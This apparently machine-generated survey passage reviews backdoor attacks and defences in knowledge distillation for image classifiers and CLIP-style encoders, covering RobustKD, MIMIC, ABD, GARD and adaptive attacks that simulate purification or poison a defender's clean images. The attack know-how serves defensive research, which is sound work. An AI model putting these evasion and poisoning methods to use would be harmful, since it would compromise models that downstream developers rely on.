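In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustKD for developers who want a model that is both smaller and clean. To show that the threat was practical, they uploaded a backdoored classifier to Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and distilled it, and the trigger still worked on the student.

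RobustKD relies on feature variance, which measures how spread out the numbers in a layer's output are. Its developers compared three backdoored models with clean ones on 100 images and found higher variance in the backdoored models, typically by at least 30%. They suggest that a backdoored model concentrates on one region of the image, while a clean model spreads its attention more widely.

The defence adds a correction to the teacher's features $F_T$ before the student sees them:

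$$F'_T = F_T + m\,p$$

Here $p$ is a grid of numbers the same size as the features, which starts as their average over some clean images, and $m$ sets its strength. The defender adjusts the correction to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, B(F'_T)\big) + \mathrm{Var}(F'_T)$$

where $B$ is the teacher's final classification layer. The first term keeps the corrected features useful for classifying clean images, and the second evens them out. The student then learns to match $F'_T$ instead of $F_T$.

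Suppose three features of a car photograph have the values 6, 1 and 1, which gives a variance of about 5.6. A correction of −2, 0.5 and 0.5 changes them to 4, 1.5 and 1.5 and reduces the variance to about 1.4. The first feature is still the largest, so the teacher may still answer "car", but the student copies a weaker version of that feature. The variance here is presumably the spread within one image's features, because adding the same correction to every image could not change the variance between images.

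Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that survive ordinary feature distillation, each on 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student. CKD drives chosen neurons in the teacher towards a fixed value when the trigger is present, and the latent backdoor attack (LBA) ties the trigger to features in the middle of the network. With ordinary feature distillation, the students' average attack success rate was 84.6% for CKD and 71.3% for LBA. With RobustKD, the averages fell to 6.8% and 4.7%, and clean accuracy was about three points lower.

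Chen and colleagues report that RobustKD reduces ASR by an average of 85%. This matches the gap between the average ASR of the teachers (91.0%) and that of the RobustKD students (5.8%). Compared with ordinary distillation, the reduction is about 72 percentage points. They report no results for other defences. An obvious comparison would be purifying the teacher with NAD and then distilling it, which Wang and Zhao later found to work against BackWeak.

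It is also unclear how much the variance term contributes. With only the cross-entropy, RobustKD still removed most of the backdoor, and in the best case the student's ASR was 2%. Using only the variance term removed more of the backdoor but usually lowered accuracy by about six points. Correcting several layers also mattered, since a student similar to its teacher kept an ASR of at least 69% when RobustKD corrected only the last one.

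A more basic problem is that the published algorithm uses the student's ASR after each round to decide when to stop and which value of $m$ to keep. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR. In practice the effect may be modest, since RobustKD removed at least 70% of the backdoor over a range of values of $m$.

### An attacker who hides the variance

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows that RobustKD reduces feature variance. They therefore add a term to CKD's training loss that lowers the variance of the backdoored teacher's features, so that the defence has less to correct. Chen and colleagues trained one such teacher on CIFAR-100, which had an ASR of 90.56%, and distilled it into four students with RobustKD. The table compares these students with their counterparts under ordinary CKD.

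| Student | ASR, ordinary CKD | ASR, adaptive CKD |
|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-4 | 13.32% | 16.14% |
| WRN 28-2 | 10.94% | 19.43% |
| WRN 16-2 | 4.32% | 14.42% |
| ResNet 56 | 3.31% | 12.86% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) nearly doubled, from 8.0% to 15.7%, so knowing the defence helped this attacker more than it helped the one in NAD's adaptive test. Chen and colleagues conclude that RobustKD still removes 75% of the backdoor, again measured as the drop from the teacher's ASR.

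That figure could overstate how well the defence works. Adding the variance term may have made the backdoor less likely to survive any distillation, and the researchers did not test the adaptive teacher with ordinary distillation. If ordinary distillation gave an ASR of 90%, RobustKD would have removed most of the backdoor that would otherwise have reached the student, but if it gave 30%, only about half. The researchers also do not report how far the variance fell, so the attack may not have disguised the backdoor as intended.

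The attacker optimised only the teacher's variance, not the attack success rate on a student trained with RobustKD. A stronger attacker could train a surrogate student with RobustKD, as ADBA does with ordinary distillation, and adjust the teacher until the trigger worked on that student. The teacher's variance would then matter only as far as it affected the trigger's success.

### Encoders without labels

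Many developers download an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and train a small classifier on top of it. Contrastive learning, a common self-supervised method, trains the encoder without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. A backdoored encoder gives images containing the attacker's trigger features like those of the attacker's target class, and classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor.

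Pre-trained encoders are harder to purify because a defender has no class labels to train against and may not know how others will use the encoder. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed MIMIC for this case in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*. Its student has the same architecture as the suspect encoder but starts from random weights. The defender has 2,000 clean images, 4% of the pre-training set.

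MIMIC decides how closely the student should match each layer by measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If $X$ is one of four equally likely classes and knowing $Z$ narrows it to two, the mutual information is one bit. MIMIC works in three steps.

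1. Run the clean images through the suspect encoder and train a small network to estimate the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features.
2. Give layers with higher estimates a larger weight.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's final features and, using those weights, its attention maps. A contrastive loss on the same images helps the student learn useful features of its own.

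Han and colleagues support the weighting with a theorem. Each layer receives its input from the one before, so information about the final features can only stay the same or increase towards the output. They conclude that benign knowledge is mostly in the last layer. But the theorem holds for any such network, with or without a backdoor, so it doesn't distinguish benign from malicious knowledge.

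They also found that mutual information stayed close to zero in every layer when the inputs had the trigger. A likely reason is that the backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same features, which leaves little uncertainty for any layer to reduce. This would distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but the defender has only clean images from which to compute the weights. In effect, the weights make the student match later layers more closely. This lowered the ASR in their tests, though perhaps not because it located benign knowledge.

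MIMIC was tested against BadEncoder, which tampers with the encoder's training, and BASSL, which only poisons the pre-training images. The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square. The table gives averages over six combinations of pre-training dataset and classification task, with each defence using the same 2,000 images. MEDIC is an earlier defence that also starts from an untrained student.

| Defence | ASR, BadEncoder | Clean accuracy, BadEncoder | ASR, BASSL | Clean accuracy, BASSL |
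|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% | 50.68% | 72.92% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% | 16.94% | 70.37% |
| NAD | 18.69% | 71.48% | 17.31% | 70.78% |
| MEDIC | 13.95% | 65.79% | 10.57% | 66.28% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% | 9.84% | 74.46% |

MIMIC had the lowest average ASR against both attacks and the highest accuracy of any defence. Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor. Han and colleagues report that in some cases clean classifiers also assign 10–20% of triggered images to the target class.

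In one control experiment by Han and colleagues, a student that started from random weights and trained on clean images still learned the backdoor. It matched only the teacher's final features, using the contrastive loss but not the attention maps or layer weights, and its ASR was 69.04%. They attribute this to the student copying the encoder's full output, which includes traces of the backdoor. Bright patches in ordinary photographs might also partly resemble a large white square, and so give the student related examples to learn from.

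The test of MIMIC on clean encoders is also unreliable. Han and colleagues ran it because a defender often won't know whether an encoder has a backdoor, and they reported accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks. All three figures match their results for encoders attacked with BadEncoder to two decimal places. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree so exactly, so someone probably copied one set of figures by mistake.

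The adaptive attacker adds a term that makes benign and poisoned inputs look alike in mutual information. This weakened the attack, whose ASR was only 33.29% before any defence and 11.88% after MIMIC. Han and colleagues explain that making the two kinds of features alike conflicts with the purpose of a backdoor. But a sensible attacker would reduce the term's weight until the backdoor worked again, and the paper reports only one result. The test therefore shows that one badly balanced attack failed, but provides little evidence of how well MIMIC would defend against a working one.

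### Choosing the teacher and student for an encoder

In a companion study, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of the distillation separately. They compared four ways of cleaning the teacher, three starting points for the student and six losses, using 5% of the clean pre-training data. They recommend a fine-tuned teacher, an attention-based loss and a "warm-up" student, which starts from random weights and trains on the clean images before distillation begins.

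The effect of the choice of student was clearest against BadEncoder. The table shows the ASR of the fine-tuned teacher and of two students distilled from it, one that started from the backdoored encoder, as in NAD, and one that started from warm-up training.

| Classification task | Fine-tuned teacher | Backdoored student | Warm-up student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5.23% | 6.44% | 5.06% |
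| House numbers (SVHN) | 37.06% | 51.71% | 28.53% |
| Objects (STL-10) | 22.51% | 24.37% | 12.23% |
| Average | 21.60% | 27.50% | 15.27% |

The student that began with the backdoored weights had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than its teacher on all three tasks. The original NAD experiments on ordinary classifiers found the opposite. Fine-tuning alone would have been safer, with an average accuracy only 1.5 points lower. For encoders, much of the risk seems to come from the student's starting weights. But even the warm-up student kept an ASR of 28.53% on house numbers, which is too high for a model that someone might attack.

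The study's abstract states that distillation cut the ASR from 80.87% to 27.51%, but the first figure matches the average over BadEncoder and BASSL, while the second matches the result for BadEncoder alone. The ASR fell from 99.2% to 27.5% for BadEncoder and from 62.0% to 9.3% for BASSL.

Small differences between these defences are weak evidence that one is better than another. NAD left an attack success rate of 51.71% in this study but 29.84% in the MIMIC paper, which has the same lead author, when both tested it on house numbers using encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with BadEncoder. The gap between MIMIC and MEDIC was only about six points for BadEncoder and less than one for BASSL.

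### When the teacher also shapes the inputs

A defender with no clean images is in a weaker position. Medical records and photographs of faces often cannot be shared, so developers devised data-free distillation, which trains the student on artificial or unrelated images. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether backdoors pass from teacher to student this way.

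They planted ten different backdoors, all older than BackWeak and DAR, in CIFAR-10 teachers and distilled each teacher in four ways. The control used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Two methods, ZSKT and CMI, create synthetic images with the teacher's help. The fourth uses altered patches cut from a single large photograph unrelated to CIFAR-10. None of the backdoors transferred to the student when clean images were used, but each of the three data-free methods transferred between three and eight of them with an ASR above 90%.

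Hong and colleagues identify two routes of infection. One is through the inputs. ZSKT and CMI look for images on which the teacher $T$ and student $S$ disagree, because those have most to teach the student:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the source of synthetic images. A student that has not learned the backdoor disagrees strongly with the teacher about an image containing the trigger. If the teacher gives lorry a probability of 0.99 and the student gives each of the ten classes 0.1, the divergence is about 2.2. It falls to about 0.07 once the student gives lorry 0.9. The search therefore tends to find patterns that resemble the trigger, and the student reduces the disagreement by learning the backdoor.

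The other route by which a backdoor can reach the student is through the teacher's labels. Distillation on patches from a photograph, which the teacher plays no part in choosing, transferred one backdoor with an ASR of 100% and another with 99.6%. Hong and colleagues conclude that a backdoored teacher's soft labels can be enough to transfer the backdoor. They also suggest that some altered patches happen to resemble a noisy trigger, so the result does not fully separate the two routes. Lee and colleagues later exploited this possibility in DAR, whose trigger already occurs in clean images.

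Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), has a remedy for each route.

During distillation, ABD uses a "shuffling vaccine" to detect suspicious inputs. The defender copies the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in the copy's last few layers. This usually disrupts ordinary predictions, which depend on many channels, but a backdoor may survive because it often depends on a few very strong ones. If the shuffled and original teachers give similar predictions for an image, the image probably contains something like a trigger. A score based on this similarity separated triggered from clean images with an area under the curve of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ABD then steers the image generator away from suspicious images or, if the images already exist, gives them less weight in the student's loss.

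Some shuffles fail to detect the trigger. The defender has no known trigger to test them with, so ABD scores a set of synthetic images and looks for an unusually large group with very low scores. If eight shuffles fail this check, ABD continues without the vaccine.

Late in training, "self-retrospection" treats the student. It searches for one small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's answers on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore it:

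$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

If the student has learned a strong backdoor, $\delta$ should resemble the backdoor's trigger. The table gives results for ZSKT with all ten backdoors and for distillation on clean images.

| Backdoor | ASR, ZSKT | ASR, ZSKT with ABD | ASR, clean images | Clean accuracy, ZSKT without and with ABD |
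|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 71.9% → 68.3% |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 square | 96.8% | 33.3% | 1.7% | 80.9% → 71.7% |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 11.1% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| Blend | 74.4% | 23.1% | 4.3% | 77.0% → 71.5% |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 square | 57.2% | 17.8% | 9.3% | 80.5% → 72.6% |
| BadNets, square | 37.8% | 1.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% → 77.9% |
| Clean-label | 17.5% | 10.2% | 2.1% | 76.8% → 67.4% |
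| Invisible, few pixels | 8.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 72.8% → 69.4% |
| Invisible, whole image | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 82.0% → 70.7% |
| SIG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77.9% → 72.2% |

ABD reduced the average ASR from 48.3% to 11.1% and clean accuracy from 78.3% to 72.0%. It helped most where the backdoor had transferred strongly. Where almost nothing had transferred, it reduced accuracy for no benefit, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell these cases apart. Distillation on clean images had a lower average ASR than ABD, at 4.7%, and higher clean accuracy, at 75.8%.

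Hong and colleagues tried ABD on the other two data-free methods with two backdoors each. With CMI, the ASR fell from 95.9–99.0% to 6.0–8.0%. With the photograph patches, it fell from about 100% to 14.5% for one backdoor and to 21.8% for the other, where accuracy also dropped by 20 points.

The two remedies address different failures. With the check on shuffles turned off, the vaccine alone cut the BadNets grid to 0.3% but the Trojan watermark only to 57.0%. Self-retrospection alone left the grid at 76.2% and the watermark at 44.1%. Hong and colleagues explain that self-retrospection can miss a trigger if another pattern changes the student's answers more.

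The main experiments on ABD include no attacker who knows about the defence, but the paper's own explanations suggest how one might proceed. The attacker could spread the backdoor over many channels. Shuffling would then break the backdoor along with ordinary predictions, and the images would no longer look suspicious. The attacker could also choose a trigger that is not the strongest pattern in the student. The frequency version of DAR may already use the first strategy, because its backdoor relies on channels that clean images activate strongly.

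Self-retrospection also searches for a harmful pattern, much as I-BAU does. Min and colleagues later found that models purified by I-BAU and other defences were easy to re-infect, and the students that ABD repairs may have the same weakness.

### Running the defence inside the attack

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which repairs multimodal models such as CLIP, includes a more demanding adaptive test. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar features. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a car".

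GARD fine-tunes the backdoored model using the model's own features for clean images as the reference, where a distillation defence would use a separate teacher. For each clean image, GARD alternates between two steps.

1. Find a faint change to the whole image, and separately a patch of 32 × 32 pixels at its centre, that move the image's features as far as possible from their original position.
2. Train the model to give both altered images the features of the clean one, while keeping clean images close to their captions.

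The changes do not have to reproduce the trigger. On a model attacked with BadCLIP, which used a 16 × 16 trigger in the bottom-right corner, a larger patch in the centre still raised the attacker's target class more than any of the other 999 classes. But the type of change matters. Without the patch, GARD left BadCLIP with an ASR of 99.84%. Without the whole-image change, it left BadVision, which spreads its trigger over the image, with an ASR of 36.63%.

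The complete method used 20,000 clean images and brought the ASR below 1% for six attacks on each of two image encoders, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy usually fell by one or two points on the vision transformer and by up to about six on the ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker GARD's procedure, losses and settings. In their "simulated purification" attack, the attacker regularly checks whether the backdoor would survive the defence. After every five training steps, they copy the model, apply two GARD updates to the copy and measure how well the trigger works on it. They use the result to adjust the original. If $\theta$ are the attacker's weights and $\theta'$ those of the purified copy, the attack minimises

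$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_t, f_{\theta'}(x \oplus \eta)\big)$$

The second term is small when the purified copy still assigns triggered images to the target class. An exact calculation would track how each change in $\theta$ affects $\theta'$ through the two updates. Wang and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation, which assumes that changing an original weight changes the purified weight by the same amount. If purification halves a weight, for instance, the approximation gives twice the true effect of changing the original weight.

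The other adaptive attack, "defence-signal evasion", resembles the test of RobustKD. The attack trains the backdoored model so that GARD's changes to an image barely affect the model's features, leaving the defence little to correct.

| Attack | ASR before GARD | ASR after GARD |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, ordinary | 99.94% | 0.82% |
| BadCLIP, simulated purification | 99.58% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP, defence-signal evasion | 97.01% | 0.09% |
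| BadVision, ordinary | 99.56% | 0.63% |
| BadVision, simulated purification | 99.84% | 0.76% |
| BadVision, defence-signal evasion | 99.77% | 0.06% |

Both adaptive attacks worked very well before the defence was applied, so their failure against it is more informative than the result of MIMIC's test, where the attack was already weak. An attacker who simulates purification and optimises the ASR after it can also find weaknesses that nobody has guessed. Hand-designed changes, such as moving a trigger or lowering a model's variance, each test only one guess about how the defence might fail.

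An attacker who guesses a defence's weak point can defeat it without simulating it. InverTune, an earlier defence for CLIP, uses a small patch to identify the attacker's target class. Wang and colleagues knew what InverTune assumed and broke the assumption by replacing BadCLIP's local trigger with one spread over the whole image. InverTune then picked the class "screen" instead of "banana". The attack success rate after the defence was 72.62%, compared with 3.45% when they supplied the correct target. Simulating the defence is most useful when its weak point is less obvious.

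GARD's results should not be treated as conclusive, however. In three of the four adaptive tests, the ASR after GARD was lower than with the ordinary attack, which is a warning sign by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues. GARD works by making the model insensitive to its perturbations. The defence-signal evasion attack trains the model to be insensitive to the same perturbations, so it may be helping GARD lower the ASR.

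Simulated purification may fail because the simulation is too short. With 20,000 images, batches of 64 and ten passes through the data, the real defence makes about 3,100 updates, but the attacker simulates only two. A backdoor that survives the simulation may therefore not survive the real defence. Wang and colleagues don't report the ASR on the simulated copies, which would show whether the backdoor failed to survive even two updates or was lost later. Longer simulations and several values of $\lambda$ would make the test stronger, and they would be practical because the full defence takes about 43 minutes on one graphics card.

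GARD's other tests suggest easier ways to attack it. With 1,000 clean images instead of 20,000, BadVision's ASR after purification was 87.59%. The defence also depends on those images being clean, so an attacker who can add a few images to the defender's collection does not need to simulate anything. When Wang and colleagues added one triggered image with the target label to the 20,000, BadCLIP's ASR rose from 0.82% to 19.03%. It was 68.68% with two such images and 98.80% with 20. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the defender would have no warning.

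Han and colleagues report that MIMIC still reduced the ASR when a quarter of its clean set was poisoned. Training without labels may help MIMIC, because triggered images then have no false labels to reinforce the backdoor. GARD pairs each image with the name of its supposed class, so training on a mislabelled image teaches the model what the attacker wants it to learn.

An attacker would have to adapt simulated purification to use it against RobustKD, MIMIC or ABD. GARD starts from the attacker's weights, so two updates roughly show how the model will change, but a student that starts from random weights has learned almost nothing after two updates. The attacker would have to train a surrogate student alongside the teacher, as ADBA and SCAR do, and apply the filter to everything the surrogate learns. No test of the three filters includes such an attacker.

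## Perturbed inputs that make a clean teacher mislead its student

RobustKD, MIMIC and ABD all treat the teacher's weights as the source of danger. But an unaltered teacher also gives wrong answers on perturbed inputs, and a student that trains on those answers can learn the mistakes. An attacker can cause this by adding perturbed images to the distillation set, and a defender can cause it by accident when perturbing images during distillation to make the student robust. A developer who builds a student from the layers of a public teacher faces a related risk, since an attacker can study the teacher and compute perturbations that fool the student.

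### Poisoned images that the teacher confirms

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of cars to a public dataset, each with a red dot in the corner and the false label "lorry". A clean teacher still predicts "car" despite the dot, so the false label influences the student only through the cross-entropy term. At temperature 1 and $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the loss is lowest when the student gives "lorry" a probability of about 0.12.

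Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) get round this in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, a revised version of the paper by Ma and colleagues. They perturb each poisoned photograph until the clean teacher's classification matches the false label, "lorry", even with the dot in place. Both terms of the loss then push the student towards "lorry", whatever the value of $\alpha$. The perturbation differs from one photograph to the next while the dot stays the same, which is presumably why the student learns to react to the dot. The attacker can later add the dot to an unperturbed photograph of a car, and the student will classify it as a lorry although the teacher still classifies it as a car.

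They tried 15 ways of computing the perturbation on CIFAR-10, with the same network design for teacher and student and a temperature of 5. The main one was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The table shows some of the results.

| Perturbation method | Student ASR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Student ASR, $\alpha = 1$ | Clean accuracy, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $1$ |
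|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned images | 4% | 3% | 74%, 77% |
| PGD | 99% | 99% | 79%, 81% |
| PGD with an $L_2$ limit | 91% | 81% | 80%, 82% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 68% | 24% | 70%, 82% |
| One-pixel | 82% | 56% | 70%, 61% |
| Pixle | 45% | 24% | 61%, 61% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 13% | 6% | 78%, 82% |

The first row shows a control that was missing for SCAR, a student trained without poisoned images. The trigger had almost no effect on this student, so the high rates in the rows below come from the poisoning.

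Carlini and Wagner's attack, the most effective against defensive distillation, was the least useful here. It looks for the smallest change that works, so its images may only just cross into the target class. A teacher that gives such an image 0.51 for lorry and 0.49 for car teaches the student very little about the dot. The one-pixel and Pixle methods were less successful than most of the others, which need the teacher's gradients and not just its scores. This suggests that an attacker without a copy of the teacher would find the attack harder.

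Only seven of the fifteen methods reached an ASR above 90% at both values of $\alpha$, although Wu and colleagues write that most did. Some results also look unstable. One variant of the fast gradient sign method had an ASR of 7% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% at $\alpha = 1$, which is hard to explain when both terms of the loss favour the same class. The published error margins would not reveal such instability, because they describe variation over the last 30 epochs of training rather than across separate runs.

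The CIFAR-100 experiment added 500 poisoned images, one for every training image in the class under attack, which made up about 1% of the dataset. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the ASR of an ordinary trigger with a false label fell from over 80% to nearly zero, while the ASR of the perturbed images stayed above 70%.

They also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, measured as a share of a single class. At 10%, which is 500 images and again about 1% of the whole set, the ASR was about 75%. It rose to over 95% at a rate of 100%, with little gain beyond 60%, and clean accuracy stayed at around 75%. However, $\alpha$ was 0.5 in this test, so the false labels also contributed, and there are no results for an ordinary trigger at the lower rates. It is therefore unclear how much of the 75% ASR came from misleading the teacher.

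No controlled test has varied the temperature. It was 5 in most experiments and 1 in an experiment on the student's size. In that experiment, ASR fell from over 95% to just above 90% as the student shrank from 11.2 million parameters to 3.0 million. The attack therefore works at both temperatures. But better-trained students might respond differently. Those in the size experiment had a clean accuracy of only about 62%, and even the better ones in other experiments were well below the 90% that Wang and Zhao's CIFAR-10 networks reached.

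Checking for poison by comparing each label with the teacher's prediction would catch the ordinary attack but miss this one. A person looking at the images would notice cars labelled as lorries, but at $\alpha = 1$ the attack needs no labels, so the attacker could contribute unlabelled photographs that look like cars with a red dot. Wu and colleagues suggest making the teacher more resistant to perturbations but did not test any defence.

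### Adversarially robust distillation

Developers usually make a classifier resist perturbations through adversarial training. At each step, the developer computes a perturbation that fools the current model and trains the model to classify the perturbed image correctly. This works best with large networks, so developers who need a small network have a reason to transfer robustness to it from a large one by distillation.

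Micah Goldblum and colleagues introduced Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) for this purpose in 2020. The teacher has already had adversarial training. For each clean image $x$, the student's current weights determine a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ that fools the student, and the student then learns to give $\tilde{x}$ the soft labels that the teacher gives $x$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\, D\big(p_T(x),\, p_S(\tilde{x})\big)$$

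Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a clean car photograph 0.60 for car, 0.22 for lorry and 0.17 for carrot, and a perturbation makes the student classify it as a lorry. ARD trains the student to give the perturbed photograph the same probabilities that the teacher gave the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues generally set $\alpha$ to 1, because more weight on the true labels of clean images made students less robust. They found that a student could become more robust than a teacher of the same design.

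Unlike defensive distillation, ARD exposes the student to attacks during training and does not depend on gradient masking, but it assumes that a robust teacher provides reliable guidance. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* by giving the teacher the perturbed images that the student generated. The teacher's accuracy on these images fell as training proceeded. They explain that the teacher was trained only against perturbations computed for itself, while those computed for the student become harder as the student grows more robust. Imitation may add to the problem, because a perturbation that fools one model is more likely to fool another that behaves similarly.

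They divide the images into three groups and treat each differently.

- If the teacher classifies both the clean and the perturbed image correctly, the student should trust it.
- If the teacher is right about the clean image and wrong about the perturbed one, the student should trust it partially.
- If the teacher is wrong about both, the student should rely on its own answer to the clean image.

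They argue that a teacher can't be wrong about the clean image and right about the perturbed one. That would follow if the perturbation targeted the teacher, but it targets the student, so such cases could occur.

Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), replaces the three groups with a continuous weight. If $p_T(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the teacher gives the true class on the perturbed image, the weight is

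$$w = p_T(y \mid \tilde{x})^{\beta}$$

In the version based on ARD, the student still matches the teacher's answer to the clean image at full strength. An extra term, with weight $1-w$, trains it to give the perturbed image the same answer as the clean one. With the main setting of $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ falls slowly as the teacher's probability for the true class drops. When that probability is 0.9, $w$ is 0.99 and the extra term has little effect. When it is only 0.01, $w$ is still 0.63. For about the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, IAD fixes $w$ at 1 because the student's own answers are not yet reliable.

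The strongest test used was AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning and includes one that works without gradients. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the ARD-based version of IAD, where the teacher and student have the same network design. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy.

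| Dataset and teacher's training | Teacher | ARD student | IAD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.66% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 21.55% | 23.34% | 23.66% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.46% | 25.36% | 25.84% |

IAD beat ARD in every row, but by at most 0.61 points, and IAD's clean accuracy was about one point lower on CIFAR-10. Chance and tuning matter when gaps are this small. In one of the paper's experiments, lowering ARD's temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.36% to 55.81%, slightly above IAD's result at that temperature.

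Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later found the reverse order in *AdvFunMatch*. They tested both methods with two pairs of networks on the same two datasets, and ARD beat IAD under AutoAttack in all four cases, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. They used both methods only as baselines for their own method, so they had little reason to favour ARD over IAD.

Their own method is further evidence against distrusting the teacher on perturbed images. It searches for the perturbation that makes teacher and student disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher on that image, with no true labels to correct the teacher's errors. On CIFAR-10, this student reached 52.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.18% for ARD and 48.40% for IAD. The teacher was unusually robust, scoring 67.31% under the same attack, so its predictions on perturbed images were more reliable than those of the teachers in the 2021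 experiments. Even so, the ARD student gained little from it, scoring about one point above the result Zhu and colleagues obtained with a teacher at 46.70%, although the training procedures differed.

### Why a more robust teacher can do harm

Images that the teacher gets right may provide a better explanation. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starts, and identified the training images that all 60 failed to classify robustly. Of the 50,000 training images, there were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. A small student may therefore be unable to learn an image robustly even though its large teacher has done so.

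They argue that a confident teacher does damage on these "robustly unlearnable" images. Take two classes, and let $z$ and $z_T$ be the margins by which student and teacher favour the true class. With $\sigma$ turning a margin into a probability, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z) - \sigma(z_T)$$

If the student can't use the feature that identifies the car in a difficult photograph, its margin is near 0 and its probability near 0.5. A teacher that assigns car a probability of 0.99 produces a derivative of −0.49, so training keeps pushing the student to become more confident. The student can do so only by memorising accidental details of that photograph, and an attacker can then exploit its sensitivity to such details on other images. If the teacher also assigns car 0.5, the derivative is zero and training doesn't push the student to memorise them.

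Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network. The student learns the feature it can use under either teacher. With an uncertain teacher, its error on new images under attack approaches zero, but with a confident one it stays at about one half or more, no better than guessing between two classes. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the difficult feature at all. Real networks are less limited, so the experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice.

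In one experiment, they replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. Robustness fell steadily in students of a confident teacher but stayed stable in students of an uncertain one. They also compared two public teachers across five distillation methods, including ARD and IAD. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and about 2.3 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten. On the unlearnable images, average entropy was 0.059 for one teacher and 1.882 for the other.

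| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, confident teacher | AutoAttack accuracy, uncertain teacher | Robust accuracy lost after the peak, confident and uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04, 0.40 points |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62, 0.71 points |
| Average of five methods | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23, 0.53 points |

Changing the teacher made a difference of about ten points on average, while IAD's partial trust improved on ARD by less than half a point with the confident teacher. The theory suggests that IAD helped so little because it gives the teacher less weight when the teacher is wrong about a perturbed image, whereas the harmful teacher is confidently right about images that the student cannot learn.

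These two teachers differ in size and training as well as in confidence, so the table alone cannot show that confidence is the cause. Lee and Chung also tested a wider collection of public models and found that a teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with the student's robustness. The teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's, so a developer who picks the most robust teacher may do badly. Clean accuracy averaged 84–85% with both teachers, so checking it would not reveal the problem. However, much of the robustness was lost late in training, and a developer who kept the most robust version of the student would avoid a good part of that loss.

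### Perturbations computed from a public teacher

In transfer learning, a developer copies a trained network, replaces its final layer and trains the result on a new task. The literature calls the original the teacher and the new model the student, although the student reuses the teacher's weights instead of learning to match its outputs. Developers often freeze the early layers, which saves time and works with little data. Anyone who downloads the teacher then knows many of the student's weights.

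Bolun Wang and colleagues turned this into an attack in 2018. The attacker has the teacher but cannot see inside the student, and alters a source image $x_s$ to resemble a target image $x_t$ at a chosen layer $K$. If $H_K$ gives the teacher's features at that layer, the attacker looks for an altered image $x_s'$ that minimises

$$D\big(H_K(x_s'),\, H_K(x_t)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x_s', x_s) < P$$

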